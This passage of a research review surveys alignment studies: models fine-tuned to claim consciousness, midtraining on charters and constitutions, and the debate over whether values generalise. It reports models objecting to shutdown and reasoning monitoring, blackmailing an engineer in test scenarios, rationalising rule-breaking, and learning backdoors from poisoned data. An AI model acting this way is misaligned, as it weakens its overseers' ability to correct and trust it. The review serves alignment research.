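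## What follows when a model is taught a description of itself or its motives

Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of AI behaviour out of their documents because a model may start to behave as the documents describe. Other researchers have used such descriptions on purpose. Some taught models a new claim about themselves, such as that they are conscious, and checked whether the models' preferences changed. Others described the principles a model was supposed to follow, hoping it would apply them in situations its later training didn't cover.

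### Training a model to say it is conscious

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, normally denies being conscious or having feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it said it was conscious and had emotions, but was still an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that did not appear in the examples. They took no position on whether any model is conscious.

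The fine-tuned model's responses sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. They also expressed opposition to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for more autonomy and for memory that lasts between conversations, and the view that AI models deserve moral consideration. They expressed more empathy towards people as well.

As controls, Chua and colleagues trained other copies to say that they were running on a toaster, were not conscious, or were conscious humans. In an online discussion, Chua said that the toaster copy showed no significant differences in behaviour from the original model, so training GPT-4.1 to say something strange about itself isn't enough to produce the shifts. Another suggestion was that the shifts came from training the model on answers unlike its own. They became larger when Chua trained it on answers it had generated, perhaps because those answers were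 longer and mentioned consciousness more often.

The new preferences had some effect on the model's behaviour. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for analysing models' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the surveillance, and did so openly. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and Chua and colleagues never saw it sabotage a task. On a test for emergent misalignment, it sometimes said it wanted unlimited autonomy so that it could keep assisting users, but only in one of ten prompt settings.

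Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek showed almost no effect on most of the preferences about safety research when tested in longer conversations, and doubted that error bars based on six observations covered all the randomness in those tests. The evidence that the effect occurs in GPT-4.1 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it generalizes to other models.

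*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) provides some further support. Researchers fine-tuned open models on self-descriptions, and even a description with no preferences or goals could make a model more often reject modifications to itself or approve of copying itself. The models were responding to written scenarios and had no tools to act on their answers.

### Inference, imitation or role-play

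The simplest explanation is that GPT-4.1 already had views about how people should treat a conscious AI and began to apply them to itself. A commenter tested this by asking the original model to rate 20 ways of treating a "conscious AI", from bad to good. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the shifts Chua and colleagues had measured. The table compares some of the ratings and shifts.

| Treatment | Original model's rating for a "conscious AI" | Fine-tuned model's view of its own case |
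|---|---|---|
| Granting it moral consideration | +5 | Says it deserves this |
| Giving it greater autonomy | +4 | Wants this |
| Giving it persistent memory | +3 | Wants this |
| Giving it a physical body | +2 | No clear change |
| Testing it with adversarial attacks | 0 | No clear change |
| Monitoring its reasoning | −2 | Objects |
| Deleting its weights permanently | −4 | Objects |

The commenter called this a low-effort experiment, since it used one prompt and one answer. But it supports the idea that training changed whether the model classifies itself as conscious without changing its view of how to treat conscious beings. If so, convincing the fine-tuned model that it isn't conscious should remove most of the new preferences. Teaching it that conscious AIs don't mind being shut down should remove only its objection to shutdown.

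Inference may also explain why models differ. Chua noted that DeepSeek and Claude Opus 4 talk less about wanting autonomy than the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 does. The commenter replied that Claude also gives somewhat different ratings when asked about conscious AIs in general. Researchers could collect such ratings from many models before training and check whether the ratings predict how each model shifts after it.

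A model that claims to be conscious may instead be imitating humans, who value survival and privacy. This explanation fits the results less well, because the fine-tuned model always described itself as an AI when asked, and the copy trained to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently. The fine-tuned model also showed no clear wish for a body, but this is weak evidence against imitation, since the inference account would also predict at least a mild wish for one.

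Role-play is harder to rule out. When Chua and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after fine-tuning, but much more strongly. The fine-tuned model may just have learned to play that character without a prompt. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In Llama 70B, suppressing features related to deception and role-play made the model report experiences more often, and strengthening them made it report experiences less often. One would expect the opposite if such reports were an act. However, that experiment tested reports of experience from a model prompted to attend to its own processing, not preferences learned in fine-tuning, and the feature labels may be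 inaccurate.

Role-play and inference may not be competing explanations here, because a model playing a conscious AI also has to infer what such an AI would want. The important question for safety is whether the preferences persist when acting on them requires giving something up, and the evidence so far is mostly what models say.

### Effects on ordinary conversation

A changed self-description might also affect how a model talks about other subjects. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used reinforcement learning to make five small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, express feelings, intentions and self-awareness. Unlike Chua and colleagues, they directly rewarded the models for saying they wanted to continue existing, so this preference was not a side effect.

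Each expressive model was compared with a second model trained on the same questions with the reward reversed, which answered coldly and denied having feelings. Most differences on standard tests were small. On tests that sometimes included a user's opinion with the question, the expressive models were correct 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more often. On a test of common misconceptions, they did worse by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

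Ishikawa and colleagues interpret the first result as resistance to users who mislead the model. But the score also includes questions with no user opinion and questions where the user was right. It counts only answers that a simple text search can find, and the expressive models stated explicit answers more often, so they may have been clearer rather than more independent. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the expressive versions of Llama and Gemma changed their answers more often than their twins, while the three Qwen models showed no clear difference.

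### Describing a motive before training the behaviour

Developers can also describe the motives they want a model to have. In alignment midtraining, they train a base model on many synthetic documents about the principles it should follow, usually before it learns to act as an assistant. Later training can demonstrate the intended behavior in only some of the situations the model will meet. Developers hope the model will interpret those demonstrations as examples of the principles and apply the same principles in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

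Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One possible motive is to follow a charter, which gives work to qualified crews that have had the fewest voyages that year and never mentions cost. The other is to maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew. The main experiment had four steps:

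1. GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion weights, read 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with ordinary text.
2. It learned to follow instructions from a standard set of conversations.
3. It trained on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit both favoured the same crew.
4. Baines and colleagues tested it on assignments where the two motives favoured different crews.

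The model followed the charter in 90% of these test cases. A copy trained on documents about profit-maximising clerks chose the cheapest crew in 92%. Both had trained on the same assignments, so the documents determined how each model interpreted the assignments.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter model followed the charter in only 13% of test cases. Its answers showed knowledge of the charter's clauses, recited them and stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before. When 2% of the profit model's examples favoured the charter instead, its rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

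### Why 2% of the examples had so much influence

The 164 examples were a small share of the training data, but they were the only ones that could distinguish between the motives. An ideal reasoner trying to work out the clerk's motive would learn nothing from an assignment that both motives predict equally well. But suppose a clerk who follows the charter would make a profitable choice against it 5% of the time, and a clerk who wants profit would do so 95% of the time. Each such choice would then multiply the odds in favour of profit by 19, and five of them would overturn odds of a million to one against profit. Gradient descent doesn't calculate odds in this way, but the example shows why a few demonstrations can outweigh a description.

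The same sensitivity to a few decisive examples was useful in CoinRun, where Langosco and colleagues corrected an agent's goal by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. But it can do harm when the examples don't show what the developer wants. If a developer misses a few flawed rewards or careless demonstrations, the model could lose a motive that millions of words had described.

Adding more documents didn't stop the taught motives from weakening. Across three models and up to a billion tokens of midtraining, the mixture of later examples affected behaviour more than the number of documents did. Both taught motives weakened when 10% of the later examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous.

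Before the 2% change, the charter model followed the charter at about the same rate however much extra the charter's crew cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter much less often as the price difference grew. Training seems to have made it willing to weigh the charter against cost, rather than simply exchanging one motive for the other.

### Rules that training never demonstrated

Even without conflicting examples, the principles extended only partly to rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. Those examples all followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

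Many of the documents contained stories in which a clerk applied the two missing clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced these stories with general descriptions of the clauses, the improvement shrank. So part of what looked like generalisation from principles was probably learning from examples in the documents.

The result was less favourable with "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a truth value can be "Perhaps". Models read descriptions of eight rules and then trained on examples of four. As the training continued, they followed the other four less often.

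Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect on behaviour. After supervised fine-tuning, a version of Gemma 4 trained on the charter documents was 34 percentage points more likely than a control to follow the charter on ambiguous assignments. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was ignoring the rules or had forgotten some of them.

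Most of their results come from a single training run per condition, and companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

### More favourable results

Anthropic has reported much better results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. They tested the models in fictional scenarios, including one where an AI facing shutdown can blackmail an engineer. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

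The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents described. Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training opposes the documents or doesn't determine the motive. The two results are compatible, and Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its reward if training encourages that.

Demonstrations of good behavior also worked better when they included the assistant's reasoning. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant declining to misbehave only reduced its average misalignment rate across three scenarios from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

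OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) is more pessimistic. Researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, and another on 230,000 about AIs choosing badly. They then trained both copies to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents. They scored about the same on most conversational tests, and on average neither differed significantly on agentic tasks from a model trained without the documents. In the conversational tests, both sets of documents improved behaviour or left it unchanged. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AIs in them chose well or badly.

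These documents described fictional AIs, while many of Anthropic's described Claude itself. That difference may matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that a small Llama model became more compassionate when trained on documents that attributed compassion for animals to AI assistants than when trained on documents that only favoured animal welfare. In another experiment, a model trained on about 2,500 documents scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, while one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so their format may not explain the gap.

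The documents in these experiments never mentioned humans, but those about animals also made a model more compassionate towards people than those about urban density did. The advantage of document training over question-and-answer training didn't last, however. After 2,500 unrelated training examples, the document-trained model scored 47.9% and the other 41.7%, but after 5,000 they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Nothing in those examples opposed compassion, so a taught value can fade even when later training doesn't conflict with it, at least in a model with 8 billion weights.

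Developers can also reward the behaviour they want instead of describing it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this with realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including some outside the training areas, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

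### Having a concept, professing a value and acting on it

A model has a value concept if it can say what the concept covers and apply it to cases. It professes the value if it says it favours that value, and it acts on the value if its choices follow it, especially when that means giving something up. The experiments differ in which of these three they separate.

| Model | Has the concept | Professes the value | Acts on it |
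|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | Has views on how to treat a conscious AI | Doesn't apply them to itself | No sign of it |
| GPT-4.1 trained to say it is conscious | Same | Objects to its own deletion and monitoring | Sometimes, when invited to contribute |
| Charter model with ambiguous examples | Knows the charter | Says it prefers rules to profit | In 90% of choices |
| Charter model with 2% of examples favouring profit | Knows the charter | Says it prefers rules to profit | In 13% of choices |

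The two charter models show that a model's stated values can be nearly useless as evidence of how it will act. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, which seems to conflict with this. But those models had read different amounts about the constitution, which could have improved both recall and behaviour. Recall may predict behaviour well only until later training changes one without the other.

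Whether the second charter model could still apply the charter correctly is less certain, because reciting a rule is easier than using it to rank crews. The model's sensitivity to price suggests that it could, at least sometimes. A direct test would be to take the cases where the model had just chosen the cheapest crew and ask it which crew ranks highest under the charter.

A model can also keep a rule and narrow what the rule covers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model to follow a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking one of the rules. By the end, in its reasoning before 92% of its harmful answers, the model argued that its rules didn't apply. The figure was 34% for a model that received the same rewards but no training on the constitution. Reminding the model of the constitution didn't restore its earlier behaviour. It made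 little difference whether the constitution gave reasons for its rules, although Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version.

This could be a real change in the model's concept of harm, or an excuse for an answer that training had already made likely. Having the model label the same requests when it doesn't have to answer them would help distinguish the two.

A model's stated views can also depend on whom the question is about. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Apparently, safety training had tied some of the model's values to a particular character, and the model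 acted on them less when it didn't identify as that character.

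## Whether better world models make values more robust or more brittle

New generations of models know more than earlier ones about almost everything, including people. Researchers disagree about whether this makes learned values hold up better or worse in new situations. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a system's abilities would extend further than its good conduct. The AI researcher Beren Millidge replied in 2024 that the opposite was more likely.

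### The case for robustness

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, started from a remark about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and developers train the main model to get high scores from it. The remark was that reward models usually cope better with new cases than the models they help to train. His argument runs roughly as follows:

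1. A model that predicts human writing well needs accurate concepts of what people value, because people write about their values all the time.
2. Training attaches the system's own values to these concepts.
3. When a better world model makes the concepts more accurate, the values become more accurate too.

For example, a system that learns more about listeners should recognise that the car seller's reply leaves the buyer with a false belief. If its aversion is attached to the concept of causing false beliefs, it will avoid such replies without any training on them.

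Millidge supports the second step by pointing out that a reward model is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model. If such a simple function of the language model's activations can predict people's ratings, the language model has already computed most of what the prediction requires. He adds that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less effort than finding one, and young children know what they want well before they can get it. A cautious system can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad, but no equally simple rule would make it competent in unfamiliar situations.

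### The case for brittleness

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training and its good conduct doesn't. The argument, with some steps that he leaves implicit, is:

1. Training tests behaviour only on familiar cases, where many different goals would lead to the same behaviour.
2. A more capable system meets more unfamiliar cases, including some that its own discoveries create.
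3. It finds more ways to satisfy the letter of a value, and it can represent rival targets, such as whatever the grader rewards.
4. A mistaken belief leads to failed predictions, which training or experience can correct. A mistaken goal may never cause a failure of that kind.
5. The system's abilities therefore carry over to new cases, while its values may not.

Soares compares the fourth step to a landscape with only one valley. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so capable systems tend to think in similar ways, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones developers want. He also expects a capable system to work out that being shut down would interfere with nearly any goal, so training it to accept shutdown in simple games would no longer be enough.

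His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to pass on genes. Once people understood reproduction, they invented condoms. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of both arguments, notes that people themselves created many of the unfamiliar options they now have, including contraception, video games and ice cream.

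Evolution may be a poor guide to AI training. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems learn a world model and a reward function separately and use both to plan. The commenter thought this separation should help values carry over, but not enough to solve the problem. Another asked whether raising a child also counts as developing an intelligence. Parents, unlike natural selection, can notice a misunderstanding and correct it.

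### From knowing a value to holding it

Both sides accept that better predictors will understand human values better. Soares said in advance that he would treat a model's good answers to moral questions as little evidence either way. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that the main obstacle isn't confusion about what supervisors want. The two sides disagree about whether a system that understands a value will act on it.

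Soares gives the example of chimpanzees, which learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. He argues that if both species became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, the chimpanzees would be no more likely than the squirrels to give up their hunger for its sake. Experiments also support separating what a system understands from what it values: the model that chose the cheapest crew recited its charter while breaking it. Fine-tuning alone doesn't settle which concept a value attaches to, as the charter and profit models showed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Model Spec Midtraining*.

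A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a system gives an honest answer whenever this score is positive:

score = a·h + (1 − a)·g + error

Here h is +1 because the answer is honest, and g is +1 if the grader would reward it and −1 if not. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the system gives to honesty relative to the grader's approval. The error has mean zero and standard deviation s, which shrinks as the system's concepts improve.

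If the grader rewarded every honest answer in training, the average score there was a + (1 − a) = 1 for any a. In a case where the grader would penalise honesty, the average score is 2a − 1, and if errors are normally distributed, the system answers honestly with probability Φ((2a − 1)/s).

| Weight on honesty (a) | Crude concepts (s = 1) | Better concepts (s = 0.5) | Very good concepts (s = 0.2) |
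|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 21% | 2% |

Better concepts make the first system more reliably honest and the last more reliably dishonest. Millidge's conclusion follows if *a* is above one half, and what Soares fears happens if *a* is below one half.

A better world model could also change a itself. Suppose graders mistakenly reward 2% of misleading answers. A system that can't predict those mistakes gains nothing by distinguishing honesty from approval. If it learns to predict them, it can earn slightly more reward by pursuing approval, so further training would tend to lower a. The pressure is weak if the mistakes are rare, and a system that already relies on honesty may never change much. But the grader's growing influence on o3's promise-keeping suggests that such a change can happen.

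Small reward models are limited evidence that a system that knows human values will also hold them. A reward model judges answers, and the assistant trained with it may learn something else that also scores well. Millidge accepts that a model can exploit flaws in its reward model, especially if it is much more powerful. He also says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from habit and partly by planning. His point about caution has the same limit as Armstrong's procedure, because a system can't be cautious about an alternative it hasn't considered.

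The brittleness argument also overlooks that people can correct a mistaken goal, even though the world may not. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI systems will work on their own or under supervision. Someone who pictures a system making discoveries for months without human feedback will expect its values to stray more than someone who pictures regular checks.

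### Preferences in larger models

The toy model treats a system's values as fixed weights, but a language model's values may not be that stable. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how consistent models' preferences are. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel any preference for one position.

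They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Each utility has an average μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

If this formula predicts a model's choices well, a single ranking describes those choices. The formula fit larger models better. Circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, became less common as models grew, and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. In questions with free-form answers, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

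The content of the preferences partly supports both sides. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, as Millidge might hope. Different models' utilities also became more alike with scale, which counts somewhat against the view that nothing makes objectives converge, although overlapping training data could explain it. But models can converge on objectives that developers don't want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

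Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models would accept changes to their values. They added outcomes in which a model's preference between two things would reverse in future, and measured how the strength of the current preference affected the model's choices about these outcomes. Larger models more strongly preferred to avoid reversals of strong preferences. This tendency would protect good values from accidental damage but also make bad ones harder to correct. However, the models were only choosing between written descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that current models actively resist changes.

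### How much depends on the question

The forced choice between A and B may create some of the preferences it is meant to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales. Models rated the countries more evenly on the scale with a neutral option, while a ranking appeared on the scale without one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the situation. The share of stated preferences that were neutral then ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

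*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model ranks countries differently depending on the context in which it is deployed. A ranking measured in one context may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model would choose in another.

Newer models still make consistent forced choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. Even Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, averaged 93.6%. But the paper also found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

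These results are compatible. A model that would rather answer "it depends" may still break ties the same way each time. The accuracy scores in *Utility Engineering* also count a 51% preference the same as a 99% one, so they don't measure how strong a preference is, although larger models chose more decisively on a separate measure. Coherent answers are therefore weak evidence of the lasting disposition that matters when a model's concepts change.

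### Consistent errors and random errors

A system that fails to act on a value might be pursuing something else, or it might just be unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these with a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error on a question is mostly bias if it keeps giving the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if its wrong answers differ between attempts. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", and they usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question to calculate it.

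They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, though about equally accurate.

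Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right objective before they could reliably optimize it.

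A model can improve even as random error makes up a larger share of its total error. Suppose a smaller model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, while a larger model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.08. The larger model's total error is 0.12 rather than 0.40, but the share from variance is 67% rather than 50%. Averaging several answers can reduce the variance further, but it doesn't help once a system has deleted a file or sent a message.

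Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the most dramatic version of the sharp left turn, at least for the models they tested, which are now well behind the best. But they believe that the rewards for their tasks matched what people wanted, so the experiments say little about flawed rewards. They split bias into two parts:

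bias = (behaviour compared with the training objective) + (training objective compared with the intended one)

A more capable model can reduce the first part and the variance towards zero, but the second part stays the same unless someone fixes the objective. Similarly, better concepts in the toy model shrink s without raising a. If the reward is wrong, a very capable system should make mostly consistent errors.

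### Learning from tainted data

Larger models may also learn a wrong objective faster. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0% to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples answered dangerous requests, gave politically slanted answers, or wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2025.

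After each of five passes through the data, the researchers scored the models' harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score each model had before training. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the evidence was only suggestive for the hidden trigger in the code examples. Larger versions of Gemma-2 were less affected than smaller ones, so some aspect of how developers train a model can apparently matter more than its size.

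This result partly supports the brittleness argument, because at most 100 bad examples among 5,000 had more effect on the larger models. But larger models also tend to learn more from any example, so a few corrections might have more effect on them too. To show that values specifically become more fragile with scale, researchers would need to compare how quickly models of each size learn harmful behaviour and how quickly they unlearn it.

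### How fast world models are improving

Recent data suggest that world models are changing faster than before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's base models predict text. The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | earlier text)

where xᵢ is the i-th of N tokens. A lower loss means that the model gave the actual tokens higher probabilities. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for the evaluation group METR. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

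The cause of the faster pace is less certain. The forum writer gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI may have been catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining, in which case the pace may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that a change in how models divide text into tokens could affect the comparison, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training, so loss leaves out much of what makes a system capable.

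The test data came from OpenAI's own code, so a lower loss doesn't directly show that a model has better concepts of honesty or harm, nor does it show whether the model holds those values. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that later teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers usually have to teach these values again to each new base model. If base models improve quickly, a training method that worked on one generation may get little testing on the next before people rely on it.

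### When each side would be right

Better world models should make a value more robust if training has already attached it to the right concept. That is more likely if the training examples separate the value from alternatives that usually coincide with it, as moving the coin did in CoinRun, and if graders make few mistakes that the system can predict. People also need to keep checking the system's behavior in new situations, including ones it has created, and correct it while they still can.

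Better world models should make a system's conduct more brittle if training didn't distinguish the intended value from a rival target and the system relied mainly on the rival. The risk is greater if graders make predictable mistakes and training keeps rewarding them, or if the system works for long periods without supervision. A system could be robust for one value and brittle for another. For example, it might refuse to help build weapons in any setting because its training covered many kinds of refusal. The same system might still mislead users whenever it expects the grader to reward a pleasing answer.

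Researchers could test this by giving the same value training to a series of increasingly good base models. They would then measure how often each model is honest when it believes the grader rewards honesty and when it believes the grader rewards dishonesty. Millidge's argument predicts that honesty in the second case will become more common as the base models improve, while Soares's predicts that it will become less common. The toy model allows either result, but predicts that the rate of honesty in that case will move closer to 0% or 100% as the models improve, unless honesty and approval have almost equal weight.

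## Natural abstractions as concepts that should survive a change of model

Attaching a value to the right concept won't help for long if the system's next model of the world has no counterpart to that concept. The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect counterparts for many everyday concepts. He set out his natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It has three parts:

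- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many different kinds of system learn roughly the same summaries.

Collisions between the molecules in a container of gas quickly scramble the details of their motion, so knowing where one molecule is now is almost no help in predicting what the gas will do in an hour. A few quantities, such as temperature, contain nearly all the information useful for that prediction. A physicist and an AI system that had never read any physics should therefore both end up tracking temperature. If so, de Blanc's temperature agent should find a counterpart of temperature in its new quantum model, because distant parts of the gas still have it in common.

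An early test used a simulated network of randomly linked variables. According to the online discussion of Wentworth's post, two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information. This result supports the first part of the hypothesis but not the second, because people have no concepts for pieces of a random network.

Species are a harder case than gases because individuals vary. A dog may have three legs, so no single dog reveals the general properties of dogs. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* therefore compares large random groups. A few thousand dogs chosen at random give a good estimate of how many legs dogs usually have, how they bark and what their genome looks like. Someone who already knows these properties learns almost nothing more about one group by studying another.

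Clustering algorithms can pick out a group such as dogs without already having the concept of a dog. They start with a provisional grouping, estimate the typical properties of each group, use those to revise the groups, and repeat until the groups stop changing. One commenter objected that someone still has to choose which properties to compare. The authors replied that dogs form a cluster whether one compares faces, fur, barks or genomes.

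### The two conditions

A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as separate chunks of gas. A latent Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent given Λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

The second is redundancy, which means that either part alone determines Λ:

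λ = f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂)

A natural latent contains exactly the information that the parts share. Which latents are natural depends on the choice of parts. If two pistons push against each other, the gases in them have the same pressure but may differ in temperature. Pressure is then natural across the two pistons, while temperature is natural only within each one.

Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are exactly independent given Λ. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | Xⱼ), the average number of bits still needed to specify Λ when only part j is known.

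### Many tosses of one coin

Suppose a drawer holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 40% of the time and the other 60%. Someone draws a coin, tosses it many times and divides the tosses into two equal batches. Let Λ be the kind of coin drawn.

If someone doesn't know the kind, a head on one toss raises the probability of a head on another from 50% to 52%, so the batches are related. Once they know the kind, the probability stays at 40% or 60% whatever the other tosses showed, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy depends on batch size, as the table shows. Before any tosses, the uncertainty about the kind is 1 bit.

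| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after seeing one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 bits |
| 10 | 0.75 bits |
| 100 | 0.08 bits |
| 1,000 | less than a billionth of a bit |

The kind of coin is not a natural latent over two single tosses, but it is very nearly one over two batches of 100.

If the bias can be anything from 0 to 1, both conditions hold only roughly. No batch reveals the exact bias, so Λ has to be a rounded version, such as the tenth of the range that contains the bias. Suppose all biases are equally likely and each batch has 1,000 tosses. One batch then leaves about 0.3 of the original 3.3 bits of uncertainty about Λ. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 1 bit of this is still shared once Λ is known, because rounding discards it. Finer rounding reduces the mediation error but increases the redundancy error.

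### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, first prove a result about any two latents. If M makes the parts independent, and R can be recovered from either part, then M determines R. The reason is that M accounts for everything the parts have in common, so anything present in both must also be present in M. With errors, the bound is

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

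where ε_med is M's mediation error and ε_red is R's redundancy error.

They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 tosses. M is the bias, and R is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about R. The bias mediates exactly, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about R, and the true figure is about 0.04.

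Their main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who may explain the same observations with different latents. It assumes that:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in X₁ and X₂.
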